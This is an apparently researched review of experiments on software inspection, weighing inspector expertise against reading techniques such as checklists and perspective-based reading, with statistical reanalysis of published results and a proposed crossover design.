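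Sabaliauskaite and colleagues reported that individual scores had a standard deviation of 15.3 points with perspective-based reading and 11.5 with the checklist, both far larger than the one-point difference between the averages. But with so few defects, chance alone would produce about as much spread, so this experiment offers little support for the importance of expertise either. The students had also taken the same courses, and most had never inspected anything before.

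The clearest result against prescribing a technique comes from Akinola and Osofisan's *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklistbased and Ad Hoc Code Reading Techniques* (2009). They asked 20 final-year students at the University of Ibadan to inspect, over the internet, a 156-line Java program seeded with 18 defects. Ten had a checklist on the screen, and ten read ad hoc, with no guidance. The researchers report that ad hoc readers found 42.8% of the defects and checklist readers 34.5%, a difference that was not significant.

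Those averages are odd, because Akinola and Osofisan sorted each group into teams of one, two, three and four people and then averaged the four team results. The student in the team of one therefore counted four times as much as each student in the team of four. The ad hoc group's team of one had that group's lowest score, and the checklist group's tied for its highest. An ordinary average of the individual scores, which the paper lists, is 45.6% for ad hoc reading and 33.3% for the checklist. The standard deviation within each group was only 8 or 9 points, and the 12-point difference is significant on a standard test of the 20 scores, with a p-value of about 0.005.

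In this experiment, technique made a bigger difference than the typical gap between individuals, but inspectors with the prescribed checklist did worse than those without it. Nobody used perspective-based reading, so the result is not direct evidence against it. The result suggests that a prescribed technique can be worse than none, perhaps because a checklist draws attention away from defects it does not mention. With ten people in each group, the better inspectors may also have ended up in the group without the checklist by chance.

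### The average effect

Attempts to combine experiments across research groups have had mixed results. Laitenberger and colleagues cite a 1999 meta-analysis by Hayes of five experiments on defect-based reading, the technique Porter, Votta and Basili tested. The combined result favoured the technique, but the estimated size of the effect varied a lot, and two of the five experiments had found no advantage. Sabaliauskaite and colleagues cite a 2002 comparison by Claes Wohlin and colleagues of 31 data sets from inspections of requirements and code, in which checklists did better than both ad hoc and perspective-based reading. The data sets came from experiments with different documents and people, so the comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment that holds these constant.

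The pooled Bosch result is the most careful estimate of the effect of perspective-based reading among these sources, but it covers one company and one set of instructions. Its unadjusted effect size of 0.7 is also for pairs of inspectors. The four NASA comparisons give effects for individuals of roughly 0.5, 0, 0.65 and 0.15 on the same scale, and the Osaka experiment gives about −0.1. Oliver Laitenberger helped to run all the experiments here that favoured perspective-based reading, including the NASA trials, and the researchers usually wrote the instructions themselves. People who believe in a technique may teach it better, or compare it with a weaker checklist than supporters of checklists would have written.

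Perspective-based reading seems to help on average, by between nothing and 15 percentage points, when inspectors learn it properly and still see the whole document. This supports using a good technique, but not the claim that technique matters most. In every case in the NASA trials, which provide the best direct comparison, an inspector one standard deviation above average beat an average colleague by more than the new technique added. Even the best of the four results, the 7.5-point gain, would move an average inspector only to about the 74th percentile of people using the usual technique. That is a good improvement from a short course, and it doesn't require knowing in advance who the best inspectors are.

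## The view that the best technique depends on the inspector

An average gain of a few points could come from a technique that helps everyone slightly, or from one that helps some inspectors a lot and hinders others. Supporters of the third view think techniques often have such uneven effects. In the office keypad example, a novice who has to write tests may not know where to start, so a procedure that spells out the steps should help. Someone who has tested locks for ten years would probably try a right code between two wrong ones straight away, so the procedure would only delay her. If so, researchers can't rank the inspector's effect against the technique's, because neither is fixed.

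Carver developed this view in the doctoral thesis *The Impact of Background and Experience on Software Inspections* (2003), which Basili supervised. Carver wanted to know how inspectors' backgrounds affect what they find.

### Four groups in Brazil

José Maldonado repeated the 1994 NASA trial four times at the University of São Paulo, working with Carver and others at the University of Maryland. The first two groups were undergraduates with little experience. The other two were graduate students and professional developers, and the fourth was the most experienced. Each group compared perspective-based reading with a checklist on the parking garage and cash machine documents. The table gives the average share of defects inspectors found.

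| Group | Garage, perspective-based | Garage, checklist | Cash machine, perspective-based | Cash machine, checklist | Average gain from perspective-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (undergraduates) | 15.3% | 15.6% | 11.7% | 7.5% | +2 points |
| 2 (undergraduates) | 15.3% | 13.5% | 12.3% | 10.2% | +2 points |
| 3 (experienced) | 17.7% | 14.5% | 6.6% | 12.9% | −2 points |
| 4 (most experienced) | 8.7% | 17.7% | 10.3% | 15.6% | −7 points |

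Among the undergraduates, perspective-based reading worked about as well as the checklist or slightly better. In the most experienced group, inspectors found fewer defects with it than with the checklist on both documents, and only half as many on the garage document. Experience seemed to help with the checklist, as the average share of defects found across the two documents rose from about 12% in the first group to 17% in the fourth. With perspective-based reading, it fell from about 14% to under 10%.

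Maldonado talked to the participants afterwards, and the researchers concluded that the amount of detail in the instructions was responsible. The undergraduates' instructions, like those at NASA, told them what to build but little about how. The experienced groups had a step-by-step procedure. The testers among them, for instance, had to use equivalence partitioning, which sorts possible inputs into classes the program should treat alike and tests a value from each class.

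Carver hypothesizes that the level of detail in a technique's instructions has to fit the inspector's experience in the perspective they take on. Experienced testers already have their own way of working out a set of tests, so a prescribed procedure interferes with a method that works. Inexperienced testers need the steps because they have no method of their own. The relevant experience is specific to the perspective, so an experienced tester who has to read as a designer may need the detailed instructions.

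The trouble is that only the experienced groups received the detailed instructions. To test the hypothesis, one would need results for all four combinations of experience and detail, and the Brazilian groups supplied two:

| | Little detail | Step-by-step procedure |
|---|---|---|
| **Undergraduates** | Small gain over the checklist | Not tried |
| **Experienced inspectors** | Not tried | Loss against the checklist |

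The same results would appear if step-by-step procedures hurt everybody's performance, or if experienced people did worse with perspective-based reading no matter how the instructions were written. Language could also explain the results. The participants' first language was Portuguese and all the materials were in English, so longer instructions also meant more reading in a foreign language.

Earlier trials fill the gaps only roughly. NASA's developers had the less detailed instructions and did about as well as with their usual technique, or somewhat better, which suggests that perspective-based reading does not hurt professionals in general. (Carver did not compare the Brazilian results with NASA's because the settings were too different.) But at Bosch, professional developers followed detailed step-by-step instructions and did clearly better than with a checklist. One would not expect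 that result from Carver's hypothesis unless Bosch's procedures were better suited to the material.

Some of the Brazilian data avoid the problem because they compare people within a group, who all had equally detailed instructions. In the three groups with data on subject knowledge, checklist users who knew more about cash machines or parking garages found more defects. Among those using perspective-based reading, people who knew less found more in all but one comparison. Carver reasons that a checklist leaves inspectors to rely on what they already know, whereas a procedure guides them. The third view predicts this pattern, but some comparisons involved very few knowledgeable people.

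### Separating detail from experience

In autumn 2002 Carver ran an experiment to separate the two, with students in a graduate software engineering class at Maryland. Everyone read the parking garage document as a tester. One version of the instructions told them to create test cases by any method they knew and then answer questions about the requirements. The other version added a step-by-step method called category partition testing. An inspector using this method on the keypad would list the features that might matter, such as whether a code is right and how many wrong ones came before it, then list the values each feature can take, and combine those values into tests.

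Carver counted students as experienced if they had spent more than a year testing in industry. About a third of the class qualified, too few to divide between the two versions, so he dropped the group that would have combined experience with detailed instructions.

| Inspectors | Instructions | Defects found | Without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | Own method | 22.1% | 24.1% |
| Experienced | Step by step | Group dropped | Group dropped |
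| Inexperienced | Step by step | 20.6% | 20.6% |
| Inexperienced | Own method | 26.5% | 21.8% |

Carver expected the inexperienced students without a procedure to do worst, since they had neither experience nor help, but they did best. He then looked for outliers and removed two people, an experienced one with a low score and an inexperienced one who had scored high using their own method. Both removals moved the averages towards the hypothesis, but the inexperienced students still did slightly better without the procedure than with it. This was so even though a few students who had come across category partition testing in a testing course they were taking were all in the group that used the procedure.

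Carver's chapter on the experiment doesn't give the size of each group, but the experienced group must have had at most 12 members, because removing one person raised its average by two points and nobody can score below zero. With so few people, one unusual inspector can change the ranking of the groups, as happened here.

Carver also compared the results with older ones for the same document. The experienced testers in 2002, who had no procedure, found significantly more defects than the experienced Brazilians, who had one. But the Brazilian figures he used are identical to those for everyone who read that document with perspective-based reading, so they probably include designers and users as well as testers. In a 1997 Maryland class, students with the detailed equivalence partitioning procedure found 27.1% of the defects, slightly more than the experienced testers found without a procedure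 in 2002.

Some students told Carver that the document was so simple that they would have found most of the same defects without a technique. He therefore restricted the hypothesis to requirements documents "of sufficient complexity". He may be right, but he made this change after seeing the data. His method, grounded theory, involves adjusting each hypothesis until it fits the latest results, and Carver warns that conclusions reached this way depend heavily on the data at hand. The narrower hypothesis needed to be tested in a new experiment, with a complex document and people in all four groups.

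Another class gives this view some support. In autumn 2001, 26 graduate students took part in a study of whether it helps inspectors to watch a colleague first. They inspected documents using detailed instructions for reading from the user's perspective. The 14 less experienced students found about 18% of the defects on average, and the 12 more experienced ones found about 13%. The detailed instructions may have made the experienced students less effective. However, no one inspected without the instructions, so the less experienced students may simply have been better inspectors.

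### Interactions and why experiments miss them

When the effect of one factor depends on another, statisticians say that the two interact. Cooper tested for an interaction between guidance and expertise with 41 computing students at Curtin University in Australia. Each student inspected four Java programs of 12 to 15 lines, with two seeded defects in each. For two of the programs, students had a checklist of two questions, one of which pointed to one of the defects, while neither covered the other defect. Cooper also gave the students some specialised experience by showing them practice programs with defects similar to the covered ones in half of the test programs. Each student inspected one program under each of the four combinations of checklist and practice.

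This is how many of the 41 students found each kind of defect:

| Type of defect | Practice with a defect like the covered one | No checklist | Checklist | Effect of the checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered by the checklist | No | 13 | 19 | +6 |
| Covered by the checklist | Yes | 17 | 23 | +6 |
| Not covered | No | 24 | 22 | −2 |
| Not covered | Yes | 29 | 18 | −11 |

For defects the checklist covered, practice helped a little, and the checklist helped by the same amount with or without practice, so there is no sign of an interaction. For the other defects, the checklist seems to have done much more harm to students who had practised. Its effect was −11 students among those who had practised and −2 among those who had not, a difference of 9 students, or 22 percentage points. Cooper suspects that a checklist and matching experience together narrow an inspector's attention too much,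 and suggests that guidance should cover what the inspector does not already know.

That would be an important result, but the interaction was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.18). A difference of 22 points can be due to chance because an interaction is a difference between two differences:

$$\text{interaction} = \text{gain for experts} - \text{gain for novices}$$

Each gain compares two averages, so the errors in four averages add up. If there are *n* people in each of four separate groups, and individual scores have a standard deviation of *σ*, the standard error of the interaction is

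$$\sqrt{\frac{4\sigma^2}{n}} = \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

which is twice the standard error of the technique's average effect. Suppose the standard deviation is 15 points and each group has ten people. The standard error is then about 9.5 points, so only an observed interaction of 19 points or more is likely to count as significant. If a technique really helped novices by ten points more than experts, an experiment of this size would detect the difference less than one time in five. To have an 80% chance, it would need about 70 people in each group, or 280 in total, far more than any inspection experiment described so far has had in such a comparison.

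A complete reversal is easier to detect. If the technique added ten points for novices and subtracted ten for experts, the interaction would be 20 points, and the small experiment would have slightly better than even odds of detecting it. Researchers can also improve their chances by having every inspector use both techniques, as at Bosch. But most experiments of this kind would miss a moderate interaction, so a non-significant result is poor evidence that novices and experts respond the same way.

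### Guidance moves attention

In Cooper's experiment, the checklist led to 12 more detections of the defects it covered and 13 fewer of those it didn't, so the students gained nothing overall. Both changes were statistically significant. Cooper's intervals imply that the checklist multiplied the odds of finding a covered defect by between 1.2 and 3.9 and cut the odds for other defects by 16% to 77% (the thesis prints the upper figure as 87%). Even so, 27 of the 41 students thought the checklists had helped them. Cooper points out that people notice the defects a checklist leads them to but can't notice the ones it makes them miss.

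This is weak evidence about experts. Thirty-six of the students had never worked as software developers, and the "experience" that Cooper gave them was a look at similar defects in two practice programs. On its own, that exposure had no significant effect on what they found.

A smaller study by Cooper gives a better idea of how instructions might hinder a skilled reader. Ten people, half of them professionals, traced what happens in a Java audio player when a user asks for the next track, and tried to list every line of code that would run. Usage-based reading, a technique in which inspectors follow typical uses of a program in order of importance, relies on this kind of tracing. Each participant found between 33% and 85% of the correct lines, and they went about the task in very different ways. Cooper thinks a more rigid procedure might prevent some mistakes but would also leave people less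 free to understand the code in the way that suits them.

Cooper built these ideas into a mathematical model of an inspection's cost effectiveness. It divides a system into places to search, such as a section of a specification, and pieces of knowledge to work out, with defects among them. Some pieces depend on others: the keypad's inspector has to realise that the lock keeps a count before she can ask what resets it. Guidance helps when it supplies a step that this inspector would have missed, and wastes effort when she would have taken the step anyway. The model combines an inspector's experience, the reading technique and other support with costs such as searching, repairs and failures in use to predict what an inspection strategy would achieve. Cooper compared several strategies in simulations and recommends using active guidance selectively. The model explains why one technique might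 suit one inspector and not another, but simulations depend on their assumptions, so only data on real inspectors can confirm the explanation.

### Students and professionals

*The Significance of Participant Experience when Evaluating Software Inspection Techniques* (McMeekin, von Konsky and colleagues, 2009) compares novices and experts more realistically. In the study, 36 students and 26 professional developers inspected about 200 lines of Java with 14 seeded defects. Most of the developers had more than four years in the industry. Each person used a checklist, usage-based reading, or use-case reading, which also follows typical uses of the program but does not rank them by importance. The table shows the average number of defects each group found.

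| Technique | Students | Professionals | Professionals' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | 3.2 | 5.6 | 2.4 |
| Usage-based reading | 3.4 | 5.2 | 1.8 |
| Use-case reading | 1.7 | 4.4 | 2.7 |

Overall, professionals found about five defects and students almost three, a significant difference (*p* = 0.001). Technique made no significant difference in either group. The professionals' lead varied by at most one defect between techniques, less than expected if the techniques suited novices and experts differently.

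The experiment is good evidence that experience matters, but almost no evidence against the third view, that experience changes which technique works best. Each combination of people and technique had only 8 to 14 inspectors, whose scores varied a lot, and McMeekin and colleagues do not report a test for an interaction between experience and technique. Going by their published standard deviations, the professionals' lead over students would have had to differ between the checklist and usage-based reading by about 3.5 defects for the difference to be statistically significant, which is more than their average lead. The participants also had little or no training in their technique, so the results may not hold for techniques that people have practised.

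The professionals found the most defects, on average, with the checklist, even though they complained that it was restrictive and made them concentrate on the program's structure at the expense of its business logic. Students liked how easy it was to follow. A manager who relied on these comments would give the checklist to the students and another technique to the professionals. But, as in Cooper's experiment, people's impressions of a technique were a poor guide to how well they did with it.

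Stefan Biffl studied technique and skill together in *Analysis of the impact of reading technique and inspector capability* (2000). In a larger study, *Early Software Product Improvement with Sequential Inspection Sessions* (2007), Winkler, Thurnher and Biffl examined how much inspectors of differing ability gain from using one technique repeatedly. They sorted 104 graduate students in Vienna into three levels of qualification and had them all inspect a taxi management system with usage-based reading. Half inspected the more complex part of the system first, and the other half started with the simpler part.

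Students did much better in their second session. Those who reached the complex part second found 56% of its defects, compared with 34% for those who began with it. For the simpler part, the figures were 75% and 51%. Results also varied much less between students, with standard deviations falling by more than half. The most qualified students improved least. Winkler and colleagues think this may be because these students already had an approach of their own that suited them.

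This is close to Carver's idea that experts replace the prescribed method with their own. But the best students may also have had less room to improve, and part of everyone's gain probably came from getting to know the taxi system. Winkler and colleagues conclude that usage-based reading gave more support to less experienced inspectors over successive inspections. Their data fit that conclusion, but all 104 students used the same technique, so the less qualified ones might have caught up just as quickly with a checklist or with no instructions at all.

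Managers can also choose the technique first and then find inspectors to suit it. Biffl and Halling, in a chapter quoted in the glossary entry *Inspector Qualification*, suggest that organisations keep records of inspectors' past performance so that managers can choose the people who best fit the planned inspection. That may be easier than writing separate instructions for each level of experience. Biffl and Halling also warn that inspectors' qualifications are difficult to measure objectively, which is a problem whether managers choose the technique or the inspectors first.

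## How much of the variation in results comes from the inspector

If the inspector matters more than the technique, results should vary more between inspectors than between techniques. Researchers designed most of the experiments described so far to compare techniques, and treated differences between inspectors as noise. A few data sets show those differences more directly.

### Two inspectors at Lucent

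The Lucent inspections are useful here because chance decided who inspected what. Porter, Siy and Votta had found that process structure made little difference to how many defects turned up, yet the results still varied a lot. Together with Audris Mockus, they went back to the data to find out why. Porter and colleagues modelled the number of defects found in each of the 88 inspections, using the size and function of the code, the process structure, and which of the 11 regular inspectors took part. Their 1997 manuscript gives a sum of squares for each factor, from which one can work out approximate shares of the variance:

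| Source of variation | Sum of squares | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|
| Process structure | 7.78 | 2% |
| Whether inspectors B and F took part | 67.27 | 18% |
| Size and function of the code | 103.39 | 28% |
| Unexplained | 192.11 | 52% |

The shares are approximate because the researchers calculated each factor's sum after allowing for all the other factors, so the sums may not add up exactly to the total variation.

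Two of the 11 inspectors therefore accounted for almost nine times as much variance as team size, number of sessions and repair between sessions combined. The 2% for process structure is probably an overestimate, because four meaningless variables in place of the four that describe structure would have accounted for slightly more by chance.

The code's large share mostly reflects how many defects there were to find, because the researchers counted the defects found instead of calculating a percentage, and longer code tends to contain more defects. The two inspectors account for about a quarter of the variance that is not due to the code.

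It is hard to say whether 18% is too high or too low an estimate of what inspectors contribute. It is probably too high for B and F themselves, because the researchers picked them by stepwise selection, in which a computer adds and drops factors one at a time and keeps those that improve the fit. This procedure was more likely to pick inspectors who did unusually well or badly by chance in these 88 inspections, so their effects would probably look smaller in another 88. Luck alone is unlikely to explain the effects, though, since their p-values of 0.0007 and 0.0005 stay below 1% when multiplied by 11 to allow for the number of candidates. B and F also appeared in the researchers' separate models of the 233 individual reading reports and the 130 meetings. This is reassuring but isn't independent confirmation, because the defects come from the same inspections.

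However, the 18% leaves out the other nine regular inspectors. An earlier version of the model included six inspectors, but the researchers found it hard to interpret, so they raised the threshold for inclusion until only B and F remained. Any differences among the other nine are part of the unexplained 52%.

The results also cover whole inspections, which hides some of the differences between team members. In some inspections, two separate pairs examined the same code, and they usually found nearly the same number of defects. Porter and colleagues suggest that choosing people at random tended to produce teams of similar strength. Individuals reading the same code differed more visibly, both in how many issues they raised and in how many of those were true defects. Inspectors H and I raised few issues. J and K raised many, but their colleagues rejected most of these at the meeting. Most of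 the issues E and G raised concerned maintenance or style. Ranking these inspectors by issues raised would therefore give quite a different order from ranking them by true defects.

The biggest limitation here is that nobody varied the reading technique. The inspectors had no checklist or assigned roles, and in their original report on the experiment, Porter and colleagues name the choice of detection method as an important difference they did not capture. A factor that stays constant explains none of the variance, even if it has a large effect on results. Each inspector presumably also had their own way of reading, and the 18% includes whatever B and F gained or lost from theirs.

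This may be why the researchers could draw two seemingly opposed lessons from one result. In discussing the model, they suggest that organisations could improve inspections by "selecting the right reviewers", or by studying the best ones and the implicit techniques they use. In the abstract, they conclude that "better defect detection techniques, not better process structures, are the key". The two lessons are compatible if the best inspectors are good because of how they read and other people can learn to read the same way. But the data directly support only the claim that it mattered who took part. The case for techniques is that reorganising the process hadn't helped, so researchers should work on something else.

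### A checklist and 238 engineers

*Testing the value of checklists in code inspections* (Hatton, 2008) varied the technique on a much larger scale than most inspection experiments. The data cover 308 code inspections by engineers in industry over three years. Of the 238 engineers in the controlled part, those with a checklist found 13.97 defects on average and those without one found 13.40. The standard deviation was 5.12 defects.

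The difference of 0.57 defects is about 0.11 standard deviations. For two groups of equal size, one can convert a difference of *d* standard deviations into a share of variance:

$$\text{share} = \frac{d^2}{d^2+4}$$

With *d* = 0.11, the checklist explains about 0.3% of the variance, and everything else that differed between engineers explains 99.7%.

A preprint of the paper gives a test statistic of *z* = 0.055 for this comparison, but the correct value from the preprint's own figures is about 0.85, assuming two groups of similar size. Dividing the difference by twice the standard deviation, without allowing for the number of engineers, gives roughly the printed figure. Neither value is close to significant, so Hatton's conclusion that there was no evidence of a benefit stands.

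The correction does affect what else the data can rule out. The 95% confidence interval for the checklist's benefit runs from about −0.7 to 1.9 defects, or from 5% fewer to 14% more. This experiment therefore can't exclude a 10% improvement, which would be worthwhile for a checklist that fits on a sheet of paper. But even a benefit of 1.9 defects would account for only about 3% of the variance. Hatton's data therefore strongly support the view that having this checklist mattered much less than other differences between engineers. They provide no evidence about perspective-based reading, which requires the inspector to do far more.

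Hatton also reports that individual performance, measured as defects found per unit of time, varied by a factor of ten. This measure depends on speed as well as thoroughness. An engineer who finds 10 defects in half an hour scores twice as high as one who finds 20 in two hours, though the slower engineer leaves fewer defects in the program.

Hatton's analysis of "experienced" engineers is less useful, because it defines them by how many defects they found. Such a group will have high scores even if its members have no experience. The definition also distorts any comparison of techniques within the group. Suppose four engineers would find 12, 14, 16 and 18 defects without a checklist, and a checklist adds two to every score. If anyone who finds at least 15 counts as experienced, the experienced engineers average 17 without the checklist and 18 with it. The average rises by only one because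 the engineer who would have found 14 defects now finds 16 and joins the group. To test whether experience matters, a researcher has to measure it independently of the result, for example by asking people how long they have inspected code or by scoring them on a different program first.

### From 6% to 93%

People who argue for the importance of the inspector often point to the gap between the best and the worst. Carver collected the lowest and highest scores from several experiments at NASA and in university classes. Here are some of them:

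| Study | Document | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA, 1994 | NASA document A | 5% | 28% |
| NASA, 1994 | Cash machine | 11% | 57% |
| NASA, 1995 | NASA document B | 6% | 93% |
| NASA, 1995 | Parking garage | 18% | 68% |
| Maryland graduate class, 1997 | Cash machine | 7% | 77% |
| Maryland graduate class, 1999 | Design of a loan system | 16% | 34% |

In the most extreme case, one professional developer found 6% of the defects in a document and another found 93%. These percentages are consistent with the first finding one of 15 seeded defects and the second finding 14.

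Carver presents the table as a reason to study why inspectors differ. It is a good reason, but the table is a poor measure of how much they differ because each row depends on just two people. If the weakest reader of NASA document B had noticed one more defect, the ratio between best and worst would have fallen from 14 to 7. The gap also tends to grow with the number of people in the study, since a larger group is more likely to include someone who did exceptionally well or badly.

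Luck alone can produce a large gap between inspectors. Developers in the 1995 NASA trial found about half the defects in the NASA documents. If 14 equally good inspectors each had a 49% chance of finding any given defect out of 15, the unluckiest would typically find about 27% and the luckiest about 71%. The actual gap on document B was twice as wide, so inspectors probably differed in more than luck. On NASA document A in 1994, the best inspector found more than five times as many defects as the worst. But the average score on the NASA documents that year was about 13%, and a dozen equally good inspectors would typically range from almost nothing to about 30% if the document had a similar number of defects, so that gap may well be due to luck alone.

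Results also depend on the document. After the 1994 trial, the researchers decided that the documents were too hard to understand and rewrote them to be more readable. In the 1995 trial, with different developers, the highest score on NASA document B rose from 40% to 93%, but the lowest was still only 6%. One interpretation is that an inspector's skill makes a difference only when the document is understandable.

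Carver cites a design inspection by five developers at Oracle in Brazil, in which the person least familiar with the reading technique reported 12 defects and the person most familiar with it reported 57. Carver cautiously takes this as a sign that experience with the inspection process is important. It may be, but the two developers probably differed in many other ways, and a sample of five is too small to determine which difference was responsible.

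### Why one score is not a measure of skill

The shares of variance from Lucent and Hatton have the same problem. They measure how much results differed on particular occasions, but the claim that expertise dominates is about an ability that inspectors keep from one document to the next. A single score also depends on luck, effort and how well the document suits the reader.

**Luck** is the easiest to estimate. According to Hatton, individuals found about 53% of the defects on average, which suggests a total of about 26. If all the engineers had been equally good, with a 53% chance of finding each defect, their scores would still have had a standard deviation of about 2.5 defects. This kind of luck would account for at most a quarter of the variance that Hatton observed, because some defects are so obvious or so obscure that chance hardly affects whether an engineer finds them.

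Effort is harder to separate from skill. The Lucent inspectors decided for themselves how long to prepare, and preparation time had a correlation of only 0.26 with the number of defects they found. Porter and colleagues left preparation time out of their model because the effect could run in either direction. People who read for longer may find more defects, but people who find more also need longer to examine and record them. The same inspector may also get different results depending on how much time is available, and this may look like a difference in skill.

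Different inspectors can do best on different documents. Carver's review of earlier research includes a NASA study in which people who knew less about the product brought a fresh perspective, provided they had another document to check the inspected one against. Other researchers thought that knowledge of the subject was important in requirements inspections, where there is usually nothing to check against. If both are right, an engineer who knows the subject well could be one of the best inspectors of a specification but only average at inspecting the code written from it.

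These influences also inflate figures based on more than one score per person. In the 1995 NASA trial, differences between inspectors accounted for 81% of the variation in scores on the generic documents. But that figure comes from only 14 developers with two scores each, and luck strongly affects an average of two scores. Even if all the developers had been equally good, differences between their averages would have accounted for roughly half the variation.

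To find out how much of a spread is stable, one needs at least two scores from each person. Suppose every score is the sum of a stable part, with variance *S*, and a part specific to the occasion, with variance *O*. If the parts specific to each occasion are unrelated, the two scores have only the stable part in common, and the correlation between them is

$$r = \frac{S}{S+O}$$

The correlation *r* between inspectors' results on two documents is therefore the share of the variation on a single document that comes from lasting differences between people. If each inspector is about as far above or below the average on both documents, *r* is close to 1. If the best inspector on one document is no more likely than anyone else to be the best on the other, *r* is close to 0, even if the best inspector on each document finds ten times as many defects as the worst.

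Kitchenham, Madeyski and colleagues (2021), in *The Importance of the Correlation in Crossover Experiments*, analysed 35 software engineering experiments, with 930 participants in total, in which the same people (or, in a few, the same teams) did comparable tasks with two different methods. The correlation between participants' results with one method and their results with the other averaged between 0.2 and 0.3. Lasting differences between people therefore accounted for only 20% to 30% of the spread within each method, and the rest came from factors specific to the occasion.

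The researchers expected a much higher figure, since managers in software engineering generally assume that large differences in skill persist. They mention 0.7 as a typical value for studies that test people twice. Small samples don't explain the shortfall, because the correlation averaged only 0.34 in the experiments with more than 40 participants.

However, the result may not apply directly to inspection. Most of the tasks involved understanding diagrams or code, and only one of the 15 papers behind the 35 experiments was about code inspection. Kitchenham and colleagues point out that many participants were students with the same training, who may have differed less than professionals do, and that the tasks may have been too simple for skill to matter much. People may also have had too little practice with the methods. Everyone changed methods between tasks, which lowers the correlation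 if a method helps some people and hinders others. In the five papers that reported differences between more and less skilled participants, the new method helped the more skilled ones and possibly hindered the rest, which is the reverse of what Carver's hypothesis about step-by-step instructions predicts. The experiments were also not a random sample, since the same researchers had run most of them.

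Even so, the result undermines any argument that infers the importance of expertise directly from a wide spread. It also puts the effects of inspectors and techniques on a similar scale. By the formula above, a technique that improves results by 0.5 standard deviations accounts for about 6% of the variance, and one that improves them by 0.7 accounts for about 11%. Stable differences between inspectors, at 20% to 30%, account for more, but not overwhelmingly more.

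### A design that would separate them

To compare the inspector with the technique properly, researchers would need the same people to read several documents, using each technique on more than one of them. Psychologists and statisticians call any design in which people try more than one condition a repeated-measures design. In the version that suits this question, researchers cross the factors: every technique meets every document, and every inspector uses every technique. Here is an example for four documents and two techniques, with inspectors assigned at random to four groups:

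| Group | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Document A, checklist | Document B, perspective | Document C, perspective | Document D, checklist |
| 2 | Document B, perspective | Document C, checklist | Document D, checklist | Document A, perspective |
| 3 | Document C, checklist | Document D, perspective | Document A, perspective | Document B, checklist |
| 4 | Document D, perspective | Document A, checklist | Document B, checklist | Document C, perspective |

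Each document comes up once in every position, and two groups read it with each technique. An easy document or a tired Friday afternoon therefore can't favour one technique over the other. The researchers could then describe each score as

$$\text{score} = \text{average} + \text{inspector} + \text{technique} + \text{document} + \text{inspector} \times \text{technique} + \text{remainder}$$

The inspector term measures how much better or worse a person does in general, and the technique term measures what a technique adds for everybody. The inspector × technique term covers techniques that suit some people and not others, as the third view predicts. The remainder includes luck, effort and fit.

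Every inspector needs to use each technique twice. If an inspector does well with a checklist on one document and badly with perspective-based reading on another, researchers can't tell from those two scores whether the technique didn't suit her or she had a bad day. With four scores, they can compare the correlation between people's scores on the same technique with the correlation between their scores on different techniques. If the first is much higher, techniques must suit people differently. If the two are equal, an inspector's advantage doesn't depend on the technique.

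The usual way to analyse such data is a mixed model, which treats the inspectors as a sample from a larger population and estimates how widely that population varies. *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments* (2024), a review of experiments in which participants try the methods in different orders, covers the recommendation to use these models instead of simple significance tests. It also describes the design's main danger, that the first treatment may affect the response to the second. Medical researchers can wait until the first drug has left a patient's body, but software researchers can't do the equivalent, because the better they teach an inspector to read as a tester, the more likely she is to keep doing so when given a checklist.

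Even this design can't completely separate fit from luck. That would require each person to read the same document twice, and they would remember the defects from the first reading. Researchers could partly separate the two by including several documents of each kind, such as two specifications and two programs, and checking whether some people are consistently better with one kind.

The larger obstacle is the amount of participants' time needed. In simulations by Kitchenham and colleagues, estimates of the correlation did not begin to settle until there were about 60 participants. If 60 professionals each spent two hours on each of four documents, the reading would take 480 hours, not counting any training.

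### The experiments that come closest

The NASA trials have most of the features needed to measure variation between inspectors, since each developer read two documents with each technique. The fixed order of the techniques makes the gain from perspective-based reading uncertain, but it should have little effect on the differences between inspectors because they all followed the same order.

The published results allow a rough correction for luck. The table starts from the spread in inspectors' personal averages and removes the most that luck in spotting individual defects could have contributed. The correction assumes about 28 defects in each generic document and 15 in each NASA one.

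| Run and documents | Observed spread between inspectors | Spread from luck alone, at most | Spread left over | Gain from perspective-based reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994, generic | 7.6 points | 5.6 points | 5.1 points | +4.3 points |
| 1994, NASA | 8.0 points | 6.2 points | 5.0 points | −0.2 points |
| 1995, generic | 11.2 points | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | +7.5 points |
| 1995, NASA | 25.1 points | 9.1 points | 23.4 points | +4.0 points |

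(Spreads are standard deviations, and one subtracts them by squaring them first, which is why 7.6 minus 5.6 leaves 5.1.)

After the correction, being one standard deviation above average still helps an inspector more than the new technique helps an average inspector. The two effects are fairly close on the generic documents. On the NASA documents, the differences between people are much larger than the effect of the technique in both years, although in 1994 this is mainly because the technique had almost no effect. The NASA documents described the developers' own organisation's kind of software, so differences in subject knowledge may have mattered more than differences in general inspection skill. All four estimates are also quite uncertain because each run had only 12 to 14 developers, and the remaining spread still includes any differences in effort that lasted all week.

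The experiment at Bosch varied the order, and each pair of inspectors read one code module with each technique. Laitenberger and colleagues published effect sizes with and without an adjustment for the correlation between a pair's two scores. Comparing the two gives correlations of about 0.77, 0.78 and 0.03 in the three runs. The published *t*-tests imply somewhat lower correlations, 0.71, 0.53 and 0.02, and the ranges in the next table reflect this discrepancy.

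| Run | Technique | Stable differences between pairs | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14% | 61–67% | 20–25% |
| Second | 4% | 51–75% | 21–45% |
| Third | 22% | 1–2% | 76–77% |

This is probably the most direct comparison available of inspectors and techniques in a real inspection task, and its results are inconsistent. In the first two runs, who the inspectors were mattered far more than which technique they used. In the third run, the technique accounted for over a fifth of the variance, and a pair's score on one module barely predicted its score on the other.

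The third run's result may be due to chance. Each run had only nine or ten pairs, and correlations from such small samples are very unreliable. When Kitchenham and colleagues simulated samples of ten with a true correlation of 0.25, nearly a quarter of the samples had a negative correlation. A difference in difficulty between the two modules would also lower the correlation. In each run, one group used perspective-based reading on the first module and the checklist on the second, while the other group did the opposite. If one module was harder, pairs in one group would tend to score low with one technique and high with the other, whatever their skill.

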